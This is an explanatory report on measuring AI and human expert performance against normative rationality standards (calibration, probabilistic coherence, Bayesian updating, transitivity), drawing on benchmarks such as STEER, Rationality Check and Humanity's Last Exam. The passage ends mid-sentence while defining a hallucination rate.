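# Forecasting when AI exceeds human experts on tests of normative rationality

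## What is a test of normative rationality?

A test of normative rationality compares an agent's beliefs or choices with a formal standard, such as the laws of probability, and counts the deviations. Psychologists and economists designed most of these tests for people. In the last few years, researchers have also run them on large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, which can also state probabilities and choose between options when asked.

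A standard is normative if it specifies how an agent ought to reason, whereas a descriptive theory describes how agents actually reason. For example, one normative rule is that "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone. In well-known experiments, people rated the conjunction as more probable, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. A descriptive theory of human judgment has to account for this result, but the result doesn't show that the rule is wrong, because A is true in every situation where A and B are both true.

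Hahn (2026), in *Human Rationality in Research*, likens such standards to yardsticks. Logic dates back to antiquity, probability theory and decision theory to the 17th century, and game theory to the early 20th. Hahn considers it a largely conceptual question whether AI systems really reason or decide, but only experiments can settle whether their behavior fits the standards. That second question is fairly narrow, since an agent could pass every such test and still know very little. Chater (2025), in *Foundations of Rationality*, points out that formal models of rationality cover only well-defined domains and mostly fail to capture everyday reasoning, which draws on analogies and background knowledge.

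### Four families of rules

Most of the tests that matter for language models concern calibration, the logical consistency of probabilities, Bayesian updating, or the transitivity of preferences.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. If an agent is calibrated, 70% of the claims to which it assigns 70% confidence turn out to be true. A model that answers 100 trivia questions, each with 90% confidence, and gets 72 right is overconfident by 18 percentage points. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. A perfect score is zero.

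Calibration on its own comes cheap. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone wondering about an umbrella. Forecasting tournaments therefore often use the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities p and the outcomes o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not):

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

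A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. If an event happens on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is calibrated and averages 0.21. A colleague who says 60% on half the days and 0% on the rest, and is also calibrated, averages 0.12 because the colleague can distinguish days when the event is likely from days when it won't happen.

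Probabilities must also be consistent with each other. For any event A, P(A) + P(not A) = 1, and if A implies B, then P(A) can't exceed P(B). Suppose an agent says a bill has a 60% chance of passing this year and, when asked separately, a 55% chance of not passing. The two answers add up to 115%, so we can tell that at least one is wrong before we know whether the bill passes.

Bayes' rule governs how a probability should change when evidence arrives. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

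P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability before the evidence, and P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability after it. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 9% of healthy people (its false positive rate). The chance of being ill and testing positive is 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the chance of being healthy and testing positive is 0.09 × 0.99 = 0.0891. P(E) is the sum, 0.0981, so the posterior probability that someone who tests positive is ill is 0.009 / 0.0981, or about 9%.

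Counting people gives the same answer. Among 10,000 people, 90 of the 100 who are ill test positive, as do 891 of the 9,900 who are healthy, so 90 of the 981 people who test positive are ill. Many people, including doctors, give a far higher figure because they neglect the 1% base rate. The test is still informative, because an ill person is ten times as likely to test positive as a healthy one. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds of illness by ten, from 1:99 to 10:99.

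Transitivity is the rule that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Sensible habits can break this rule. For example, a job seeker might choose the higher salary when two jobs differ by at least $2,000, and the shorter commute otherwise. If job A pays $50,000 with a 10-minute commute, job B $51,500 with 30 minutes, and job C $53,000 with 50 minutes, the job seeker picks A over B and B over C, but C over A.

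### Why a violation counts as a fault

The usual argument against incoherent probabilities is that somebody could exploit an agent who holds them. A Dutch book is a set of bets, priced at an agent's own probabilities, that loses the agent money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* supplement gives a minimal case in which an agent believes both a statement and its negation to degree 0.51. The agent should be willing to pay $0.51 for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and the same for a bet on the negation. Together the bets cost $1.02 and return exactly $1.

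The economist Andrews (2026) gives the general version in *Revealed Rationality*. If a bettor stakes b on event E at the agent's price p(E), the bettor gains b × (1 − p(E)) when E occurs and loses b × p(E) when it does not. A negative stake is a bet against E. The agent's probabilities admit a Dutch book if some combination of stakes makes the agent lose in every possible state of the world. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that no Dutch book exists if and only if the probabilities extend to a probability measure. A full search therefore finds a Dutch book exactly when a set of answers violates the probability axioms, even in ways the tester had not thought of. The size of the sure gain (the arbitrage profit) gives a score instead of only a pass or fail.

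The argument extends to changes of belief. In *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, Talbott (2008) describes three bets that together lose an agent two cents. The agent now thinks S is 50% likely given E, but will raise that to 60% on learning that E is true. The agent sells a bookmaker a $1 bet on S for $0.50, to be refunded if E is false, and buys for $0.02 a bet that pays $0.10 if E is true. If E is false, the agent loses the two cents. If E is true, the agent makes eight cents on the small bet but then buys back the bet on S for $0.60, losing ten cents on it and two cents overall. J. Dmitri Gallow notes in the abstract of a 2019 paper listed on PhilArchive that results of this kind depend on assumptions about what evidence might turn up.

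A money pump does the same to cyclic preferences. The job seeker above, holding offer C, would pay a little, say $100, to swap it for B, another $100 to swap B for A, and another $100 to swap A for C. This person ends up with the original offer and $300 less.

An obvious objection to Dutch book arguments is that the agent can decline to bet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on these arguments, the philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea only in passing, and people have argued ever since about what it was supposed to prove. David Christensen's *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996) looks for the fault in the beliefs themselves. Someone who believes P but disbelieves "P or Q" is plainly inconsistent, and someone who is more confident of P than of "P or Q" seems to go wrong in much the same way, even if no one is betting. This is probably the better reading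 for language models, because when a model gives two contradictory probabilities, the person harmed is likely to be a user who has seen only one of them. There is a separate dispute about what, if anything, a money pump proves about an agent's goals.

### Coherence is not accuracy

Coherence is how well an agent's answers fit with one another, and accuracy is how well they fit what is true or what happens. A forecaster who is certain that it will snow in Singapore tomorrow, and who gives probability 0 to everything incompatible with that, is perfectly coherent. No Dutch book is possible against this forecaster, because every bet priced at these probabilities breaks even if it snows. But the forecaster will almost certainly get the worst possible Brier score.

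Incoherent probabilities can also be accurate. Someone who gives 97% to rain and 5% to no rain is incoherent, but if it rains, the average squared error is only 0.0017. Moving the two numbers to 96% and 4% lowers the total squared error whether it rains or not, and de Finetti showed that any incoherent set of probabilities can be improved in this way. The gain can be very small, though, and fixing the incoherence adds no information about the weather.

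Calibration and coherence need separate tests, and Andrews treats them as complements. Calibration tests and Brier scores require known outcomes, which for a question about 2040 means a long wait. Coherence tests are easy to run because they require only the model's answers, but a model could satisfy every axiom with beliefs and aims that are both, in Andrews's word, "terrible".

### Knowing a rule and conforming to it

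A further distinction is easy to miss, and it affects how much many published scores mean. One sample question in *STEER*, a benchmark of economic rationality, describes a person who would rather play tennis than run and rather run than swim, and then offers a choice between tennis and swimming. Another gives the numbers for a rugby player: a 55% chance of scoring in any game, a 79% chance against lower-ranked teams, and 27% of games against such teams. The player has just scored. How likely is it that the opponent was lower-ranked? (By Bayes' rule, 0.79 × 0.27 / 0.55, or about 39%.)

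Both questions supply all the information needed to answer them, so a right answer shows that a model knows the rule and can apply it to somebody else's preferences or probabilities. It doesn't show that the model's own preferences are transitive, or that it revises its own probabilities by Bayes' rule. To test for transitivity, a tester would ask the model to choose between each pair of options in a separate conversation, then check whether its choices form a cycle. This test has no answer key, because a preference for tennis is neither right nor wrong on its own. A person can have transitive preferences without knowing the rule, and many people whose preferences are mostly transitive have never heard the word.

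The tests Andrews proposes are all of this second kind. The tester generates choice problems, collects the model's responses, and computes how far they fall short of coherence. Andrews would keep the model in a single role within each batch of questions, because its choices as a cautious banker need not be consistent with its choices as a gambler. Andrews would also count it as a violation if the model answers the same formal problem differently when the wording changes. Textbook questions rarely reveal such failures, because each has its own right answer and nobody compares the answers with one another.

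### What two test batteries contain

*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) lists 64 "elements of rationality", from addition to auction design, and includes question templates for 49 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, expanded the templates into 24,500 multiple-choice questions, and human checkers approved 98.5% of a sample. The elements include Bayes' rule and transitivity, while calibration is a scoring measure based on the probability a model assigns to its top answer.

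The results are now out of date. Of 14 models, GPT-4 Turbo did best, at 63.6%, though it had also written the questions, which is a slight concern. On the harder game theory problems, it did about as well as guessing. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, reliably beat guessing on almost nothing. Elicitation, the way a tester draws out the answer, made a large difference. On questions about the certainty effect, people's tendency to overvalue sure things, GPT-4 Turbo rose from 0.08 to 0.51 on a scale where 0 means guessing, just because the prompt told it to explain its reasoning. Raman and colleagues had no human scores for comparison and acknowledged this gap.

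*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes human scores. It evaluates 20 models, mostly from 2022 to 2024, on tests from psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and group behavior. Some items are classic puzzles. In one, a study has 995 nurses and 5 doctors, and a participant picked at random lives in a fancy neighborhood and spends a lot of time on his career. The question is whether he is more likely to be a nurse or a doctor. "Doctor" is right only if a doctor is at least 199 times as likely as a nurse to fit that description.

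Bigger models generally scored higher, and the leading ones beat the human average on most of the bias problems. In strategic games nearly all of them fell below it. For the cognitive science part, Zhou and colleagues added newer systems, among them o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. A selection of those scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Test | Human average | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
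|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection (puzzles with a tempting wrong answer) | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Abstract card-selection task (testing an if-then rule) | 0.19 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Inductive reasoning | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Resistance to the illusion of control | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Overall, cognitive science | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

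The overall row is hard to interpret because the battery mixes very different things. Some items test conformity. The endowment-effect task compares the price at which a model would sell a mug with the price at which it would buy one, and the framing task compares answers to one problem in two wordings. But the psychology section consists of questionnaires with statements such as "I frequently examine my feelings", and it is far from clear what a language model's agreement with such a statement measures. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, the score is the rate of betrayal. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores in games to complexity, but a model that tends to cooperate would also score low, and they report that models lean toward cooperation.

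The two batteries score risk differently. *STEER* treats the option with the highest average payoff as best, a convention adopted for simplicity, whereas "Rationality Check!" gives higher marks for taking fewer risks. The axioms of rational choice require neither approach, since they allow an agent to seek or avoid risk as long as it is consistent.

Models may also have seen old test questions, with the answers, in their training data. To check, Zhou and colleagues changed the names and numbers in three popular tests and found similar scores. GPT-4o scored 0.882 both times, and DeepSeek-V2.5 fell from 0.647 to 0.588. Every score they report for this check is a multiple of 1/17, so they seem to have used 17 questions, and DeepSeek's drop would amount to one question. A model could also have learned the structure of a famous puzzle, which new names and numbers don't change. The human scores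 come from earlier published studies of each test, so they represent the average participant in those studies, not experts.

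## How well do human experts do on these tests?

Experts' scores vary widely from one test to another. Weather forecasters are within a few percentage points of perfect calibration when predicting rain, but on a textbook problem in Bayesian updating, the typical physician answers 95% when the right answer is 2%. There are hardly any expert scores on tests of preferences.

### Calibration

Weather forecasters are the usual example of well-calibrated experts. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviews the early evidence. In 1906, W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, reported on 1,951 of his own predictions. Of those he had marked as almost certain, 98.5% came true, compared with 78.7% of those he had marked as doubtful. In 1967 and 1968, the US Weather Bureau collected rain forecasts nationwide, each covering three periods.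 The stated probabilities differed from the observed frequency of rain by an average of 3 percentage points for the first period and 5 for the last. Eight forecasters in Salt Lake City had done worse in 1951, overstating the chance of rain at most probability levels. The meteorologist Allan Murphy attributed the improvement partly to years of practice with probabilities.

Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked 1.4 million forecasts that the National Weather Service, the bureau's successor, issued for 734 places between 2008 and 2010. In the cooler half of the year, its next-day forecasts had a Brier score 47% lower than forecasting the average frequency of rain every day would have. But at most probability levels, the forecasts failed a strict calibration test that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would pass 99% of the time at each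 level. Among next-day forecasts in the warmer half of the year, only those at the 10% and 90% levels passed.

An expert can fail this test with only a small calibration error, because the test gets stricter as the number of forecasts grows. If an expert gives 10,000 forecasts of a 40% chance of rain, it must rain on between 38.7% and 41.3% of those occasions for the expert to pass. With 100 forecasts, anything from about 27% to 53% would pass. Almost any forecaster fails given enough data, so the size of an expert's calibration error is more useful to know than whether the expert "is calibrated".

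Superforecasters are harder to place. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored four forecasting tournaments in which thousands of people predicted world events, and the top 2% each year earned the title. They beat US intelligence analysts on the same questions by roughly 30%, according to Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment*. That figure compares Brier scores, though, and Murphy showed in 1973 that a Brier score mixes calibration with other things:

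Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty is f × (1 − f), where f is the overall frequency of the event. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the frequencies observed at each of them. Resolution is the average squared gap between those observed frequencies and the overall frequency, so it is higher when a forecaster can tell likely days from unlikely ones. In the earlier rain example, the forecaster who varies between 60% and 0% scores 0.21 + 0 − 0.09 = 0.12. In the Weather Service data, resolution was about ten times as large as calibration error. A 30% advantage in Brier score could therefore come almost entirely from resolution, so we can't infer from it how well calibrated superforecasters are.

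Other professions do worse than weather forecasters. In a 1962 experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, clinical psychologists, trainees and undergraduates judged whether each of 200 personality-test profiles came from a psychiatric or a medical patient. All three groups were overconfident overall. After brief training in four simple rules, a group of the undergraduates became as accurate as the best of the experts, so a job title does not always indicate expertise.

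Dawson's *Cognitive Limitations and Methods for Improving Judgments* reports both excellent and poor performance by physicians in studies of diagnosis and prognosis. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 US primary care practitioners, most of them physicians and about half of them residents, for *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*. One scenario described a 35-year-old smoker with a fever, a productive cough and decreased breath sounds. The median respondent put the chance of pneumonia at 80% before any test, whereas the research literature supports 25% to 42%. Respondents also overestimated the chance of disease in every other scenario.

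### Bayesian updating

Morgan and colleagues also set a problem with the same structure as the disease example in the previous section. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Respondents had to estimate the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. About 50 healthy people test positive for every one who is ill, so the right answer is about 2%, but the median answer was 95%. Attending physicians, who have finished their training, gave the same median answer as residents.

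The clinical scenarios in this survey are more informative because respondents estimated the probability of disease both before and after a test. Dividing the odds after the test by the odds before it gives the likelihood ratio a respondent implicitly used. For a positive urine culture, the median ratio was 9.0, exactly what the evidence supports, although the starting estimates were far too high. For a positive exercise stress test, the median was 21, but the evidence supports about 2 to 3. A negative mammogram should cut the odds of breast cancer to a quarter or less, but the median ratio was 1.0, so the typical respondent didn't change their estimate. Many of the wrong final answers came from inaccurate starting estimates, and only the wrong ratios count as errors in updating.

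A study of real patients is more favorable to experts. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009, a reprint of a 1981 study) found that physicians at an outpatient clinic overestimated the probability of pneumonia but appeared to use base rates correctly. Mellers and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that *statisticians* neglect base rates. Citing it this way seems to be a mistake, and it matters because statisticians are the experts we would most like to have a score for.

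The format of a problem makes a large difference. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues (2007) gave 160 gynecologists a mammogram problem with a 1% base rate, 90% sensitivity and a 9% false positive rate, and four answers to choose from. Only 21% chose correctly, slightly fewer than the 25% expected from guessing. After a training session on translating the percentages into natural frequencies (counts of people, such as 9 out of every 10 women with cancer testing positive), 87% chose correctly.

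Mellers and colleagues gave five problems of this kind to 67 superforecasters, 90 less accurate forecasters from the same tournaments, and 186 undergraduates. They counted an answer as correct if it was within one percentage point of the right answer.

| Problem | Right answer | Superforecasters correct | Regular forecasters correct | Undergraduates correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram | 8% | 40% | 18% | 11% |
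| Detector for cracked engine parts | 47% | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Ball from one of two urns, chosen by a die | 29% | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Cookie from one of two jars | 60% | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| HIV test | 20% | 78% | 49% | 44% |

The mammogram problem, adapted from physician David Eddy's work on doctors in the early 1980s, uses percentages, while the HIV problem uses counts. Of 1,000 people, all 10 with HIV tested positive, as did 40 without it. Using counts probably made the HIV problem easier, but most superforecasters missed the engine problem, which also uses counts, so format can't fully explain the results.

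Superforecasters clearly did better than the others, but most of them still got three of the five problems wrong. Those who missed a problem were generally about as far off as everyone else who missed it. On the mammogram problem, their average error was 44 percentage points, against 47 for undergraduates. It looks as though people either know how to apply Bayes' rule or don't, and that skill at forecasting elections and wars doesn't make up for not knowing it.

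Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts comparable sets of problems before and after a brief lesson, and their answers fitted Bayes' rule better afterward. Expert baselines measured before and after such a lesson would therefore set quite different standards for a model.

### Consistent probabilities

Physicians also commit the conjunction fallacy, the error of rating a combination of events as more probable than one of those events alone. Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022), in *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, gave 215 physicians cases in which an outcome depended on two independent steps, and 78.1% of them rated the whole sequence as more probable than at least one of its steps. In one case, according to Discover Magazine's *What Happens When Medical Physicians Miscalculate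 Probabilities*, the steps were that a growth was cancerous and that a biopsy would detect the cancer. When physicians estimated the probability of each step before the combination, 70% still made the error, which makes it less plausible that they had misread the question, a common explanation for the fallacy.

Human experts struggle even to give the same answer to the same question twice. Mellers and colleagues describe a 1998 study in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure for 45 cases, five of which appeared twice. In 38% of these repeats, a doctor's two estimates differed by more than 10 percentage points, and in 13% they differed by more than 20. So a model that gives slightly different estimates when asked the same question twice isn't obviously worse than a doctor.

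Professional methods don't necessarily improve experts' judgment. Intelligence agencies recommend Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique in which an analyst rates each piece of evidence against every hypothesis. In *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found that analysts who used it gave less coherent and marginally less accurate probabilities than colleagues who did not.

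The evidence on superforecasters' coherence is limited. Apart from the Bayes problems, the coherence tasks in the study by Mellers and colleagues were about choosing evidence. In one, 173 superforecasters had to work out whether the Red or the Blue team had sent an intercepted message, and could look at two of four data logs. Knowing how often Red uses a certain cipher is useful only if you also know how often Blue does. Two of the six possible pairs of logs allow such a comparison, so random choice would succeed 33% of the time. Superforecasters succeeded 41% of the time. They did better on two medical vignettes. In one, 77% picked the more diagnostic of two tests, and in the other, 71% declined a test that could not change the treatment, compared with 38% of undergraduates.

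None of these tasks tests whether a person's probabilities are consistent with one another. ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of AI and human forecasters, could have tested this, because models in it give probabilities for pairs of events. But Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) left the pairs out of the questions for their 2024 superforecaster panel because experts' time is expensive. So neither study measures how well superforecasters follow the conjunction rule. Their accuracy isn't enough to assume they would do well, because the correlations between different aspects of good judgment averaged only 0.20 across the tests Mellers and colleagues ran.

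### Preferences

The best-known experiment on transitivity, reported in the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), used Harvard undergraduates. Tversky offered them pairs of gambles from a series in which the prize fell slightly at each step, from $5.00 to $4.00, while the chance of winning rose slightly. Many chose the bigger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series, because the chances looked almost the same. But they chose the better chance when comparing the first gamble with the last, so their preferences formed a cycle. Tversky had picked eight of 18 students for the main experiment because they seemed prone to this pattern, so the results don't show how common it is.

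Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that most of this evidence is weaker than it seems. People often choose differently when they see the same pair again, and they can do so without having cyclic preferences. Suppose someone ranks three options A-B-C on a third of days, B-C-A on another third and C-A-B on the rest. Every ranking is transitive, yet over many days this person picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. For any mixture of transitive rankings, the share of choices for A over B, plus the share for B over C, minus the share for A over C, can't exceed 1. In this example the total is exactly 1. Nearly all the data that Regenwetter and colleagues examined, including data from their own new experiment, were compatible with limits of this kind. The same caution should apply to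 language models, whose answers also vary from one run to the next.

Economists prefer to use budgets to test whether people choose consistently. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi and colleagues had more than 1,000 adults from a Dutch household panel make 25 choices online, each time dividing a budget between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. They scored each person by how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove every contradiction among that person's choices, with 1 meaning no contradictions. The average score was about 0.88, and people with more education tended to score higher.

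None of these participants took part as experts. The standard studies of preferences therefore don't measure how well experts do, and comparisons between models and people on budget choices use students or members of the public. Hahn notes that participants in rationality research also come overwhelmingly from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies.

### What "exceeds" could mean

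A model that solves the mammogram problem every time beats the median superforecaster, who gets it wrong, but only ties with the 40% who got it right. On any puzzle with a single correct answer, a model can exceed the median expert but not the best one. Forecasting leaves more room to beat the best human, because nobody's Brier score on difficult questions is close to zero.

A group's pooled forecasts are usually harder to beat than those of its typical member. The Good Judgment Project won the IARPA tournaments partly by placing its best forecasters in elite teams and combining forecasts with new algorithms, as Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues later explained. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, ordinary teams beat the crowd's combined forecast by about 10%, prediction markets beat those teams by about 20%, and superforecaster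 teams beat the markets by 15% to 30%. If these are all reductions in Brier score, as AI Impacts believes, and if it is fair to compound them, superforecaster teams' Brier scores were 39% to 50% lower than the crowd's.

Pooling judgments helps when people make different mistakes, so it would not help the physicians who agreed on 95%. Taking the median can even make coherent forecasts incoherent. Suppose three forecasters consider a race with three candidates. One gives the candidates 50%, 50% and 0%, another 50%, 0% and 50%, and the last 0%, 50% and 50%. Each forecaster's probabilities add up to 100%, but the median for every candidate is 50%, so the panel's probabilities add up to 150%. Averages don't have this problem. Karger and colleagues score the median of their panel, which is reasonable for measuring accuracy but would be poor for testing coherence.

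To compare AI with human experts fairly, the questions have to be the same, or at least equally hard. Bickel and colleagues also looked at next-day rain forecasts from two private companies. In the cooler half of the year, CustomWeather had a worse Brier score than The Weather Channel, 0.119 against 0.098. But CustomWeather was forecasting for 24 hours rather than 12, which made rain more common and the outcome more uncertain. CustomWeather did slightly better than The Weather Channel when each was measured against a forecast that always gave the average frequency of rain. Difficulty also distorts measures of calibration. The psychologists, trainees and undergraduates were overconfident overall but underconfident on the easy profiles, where they were right 87% of the time and their confidence averaged 83%. A model tested on easy questions can therefore appear less overconfident than an expert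 tested on hard ones without being any better calibrated.

Experts' scores also depend on the tools they can use. A physician with a calculator and the formula would have no trouble with the 1-in-1,000 problem, and it's hard to see why a fair contest would deny the physician a calculator while letting the model run code. Weather forecasters' excellent scores on rain are already scores for people working with computers. The Weather Channel's forecasters start from computer guidance and rarely intervene beyond six days ahead. Bickel and colleagues credit the human forecasters with adding considerable skill at shorter range, but the channel's forecasts for days eight and nine scored worse than repeating the average frequency of rain.

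Human scores also depend on effort. The superforecasters who answered the Bayes problems received an electronic book as compensation. Mellers (2015) argues in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* that the strong incentives in tournaments bring out abilities that would not show up in laboratory studies of typical performance. Some of the low human scores above may therefore come from people who would have done better with stronger incentives.

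Finally, finding no statistically significant difference between a model and experts doesn't show that they perform equally well. On the task with the data logs, superforecasters scored 41% and regular forecasters 36%, which was not a significant difference with groups of 173 and 75 people. The true gap could be zero or ten points. Many expert panels are smaller than that, and with a smaller panel, a model that is still worse will appear to have caught up sooner.

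## Do models know how likely they are to be right?

Language models usually overstate how likely they are to be right. On the best-known exam that records their confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy has narrowed considerably since January 2025. But much of this narrowing could have happened without models getting better at judging their own answers.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states its confidence in each answer.

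| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points |
| 50% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error weights each gap by the bin's share of the answers, which gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 20 = 9 points. Some tests instead use a root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. The same model would score 11.4 points on this measure, so the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable.

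Neither measure shows whether a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. The Brier score does reflect this, through the resolution term in Murphy's formula. The formula's calibration term is the average *squared* gap. Statisticians usually call this term reliability, which is confusing because a lower value is better.

Two forecasters can have the same Brier score and very different calibration. For example, two forecasters might predict the same 200 events, half of which happen. The cautious one gives a 70% chance to 100 events, of which 70 happen, and a 30% chance to the other 100, of which 30 happen. The bold one gives a 90% chance to 100 events, of which 75 happen, and a 10% chance to the other 100, of which 25 happen.

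| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Bold | 0.25 | 0.0225 | 0.0625 | 0.21 |

The cautious forecaster is perfectly calibrated, while the bold one is 15 points off on every forecast but is better at sorting likely events from unlikely ones. The bold forecaster's error is also easier to fix. The cautious forecaster can improve only by learning more about the events, but anyone who knows about the bold forecaster's error can read "90%" as 75% and "10%" as 25%, which cuts the Brier score to 0.1875. Developers can correct an overconfident model in the same way if its overconfidence is similar across different kinds of questions.

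### Where the confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask the model, which generates its answer like any other text. With some models, a tester can instead read token probabilities, the probabilities the model assigns to each word or word fragment that might come next. In a multiple-choice test, these show how much probability the model puts on each option. A tester can also ask the same question many times and count how often each answer comes up.

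Three ways of measuring a model's confidence in the same answer can give different figures. Suppose a model writes a page of reasoning that concludes the answer is B. It may then give the token "B" a probability of 99%, because the preceding text nearly determines it. But the model might reach B in only six of ten fresh attempts, and might write 85% when asked for its confidence. The token probability measures how firmly the answer follows from the reasoning already written, so it can be high even when that reasoning is wrong. Repeated sampling captures the variation between attempts but misses any error that the model makes every time.

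*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) cites research from 2023 in which models' stated confidence often diverged from their token probabilities. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that repeated sampling gave better calibration on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. But they put the computation needed on hard reasoning tests at 100 times the usual amount, so most published figures rely on stated confidence.

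A model's stated confidence is sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Han and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 a set of simple math problems. It solved 97% of them, but its average confidence was only 84%, and its calibration error was 24 points. When they changed the prompt to also ask for an explanation of the confidence score, the error fell to 9 points, even though o3 didn't supply the explanations.

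### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), released in January 2025, provides the longest public record of calibration on very hard questions. The exam now has 2,500 questions, written mostly by professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, and models must give a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer. Among the first models tested, GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right with an RMS calibration error of 89 points, o1 got 8.0% right with an error of 83, and DeepSeek-R1 got 8.5% right with an error of 73.

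Scale AI, which created the exam with the Center for AI Safety, has kept a leaderboard since then. In August 2025, the most accurate model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page answered 25.3% of the questions correctly and had an error of 50. By November 24, 2026, the top model on the Scale Labs page for the exam answered 54.8% correctly and had an error of 39. The last column of the table below shows the error a model with the same accuracy would have if it wrote "94%" after every answer.

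| Model | Correct | Calibration error | Error if always "94%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 91 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 86 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 74 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 58 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 48 |
| Second place, November 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 48 |
| First place, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 39 |

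The leader's error is 50 points lower than GPT-4o's, but the drop would have been just as large if both models had always claimed 94% confidence, because the leader answers more questions correctly. Three of the models in the middle of the table beat the 94% rule by 11 to 13 points, which suggests that they are somewhat less overconfident. Only o3 and the model in second place beat it by a wide margin. The error will probably keep falling simply because models are getting more answers right. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the exam with tools, according to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement. At that accuracy, always saying "94%" would produce an error of only 20 points.

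A low error doesn't prove much either. Han and colleagues replaced each model's stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 100 and recalculated the errors. For o3, the model's own confidence gave an error of 34, not significantly better than the 36 from random numbers. For o1, it gave an error of 83, far worse than the 45 from random numbers. The confidence scores from o3 were spread almost evenly over the whole range, and Han and colleagues saw no strong relation between its confidence and its accuracy. It had a lower error than o1 mainly because it stated lower confidence on an exam that it mostly failed. Still, o3's confidence averaged 55% on this exam and 84% on the simple math problems, so it did track the difficulty of the two tests, if not of individual questions.

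The exam also exaggerates overconfidence. Contributors could submit an exact-answer question only if several leading models got it wrong, so the exam left out questions that those models answered confidently and correctly. Newer models weren't used in that filter, which may explain some of their lower error. The answer key also has mistakes, so a model can look overconfident when it confidently gives the right answer. FutureHouse, a research organization, estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the exam, measures how flaws in the questions and answers bias reported accuracy and calibration.

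### Willingness to guess

A model that doesn't know an answer can say so instead of guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, launched its AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025 to measure how often models do this on difficult factual questions. Most tests don't penalize wrong answers, which rewards models for attempting every question and encourages companies to train them to do so.

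Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as:

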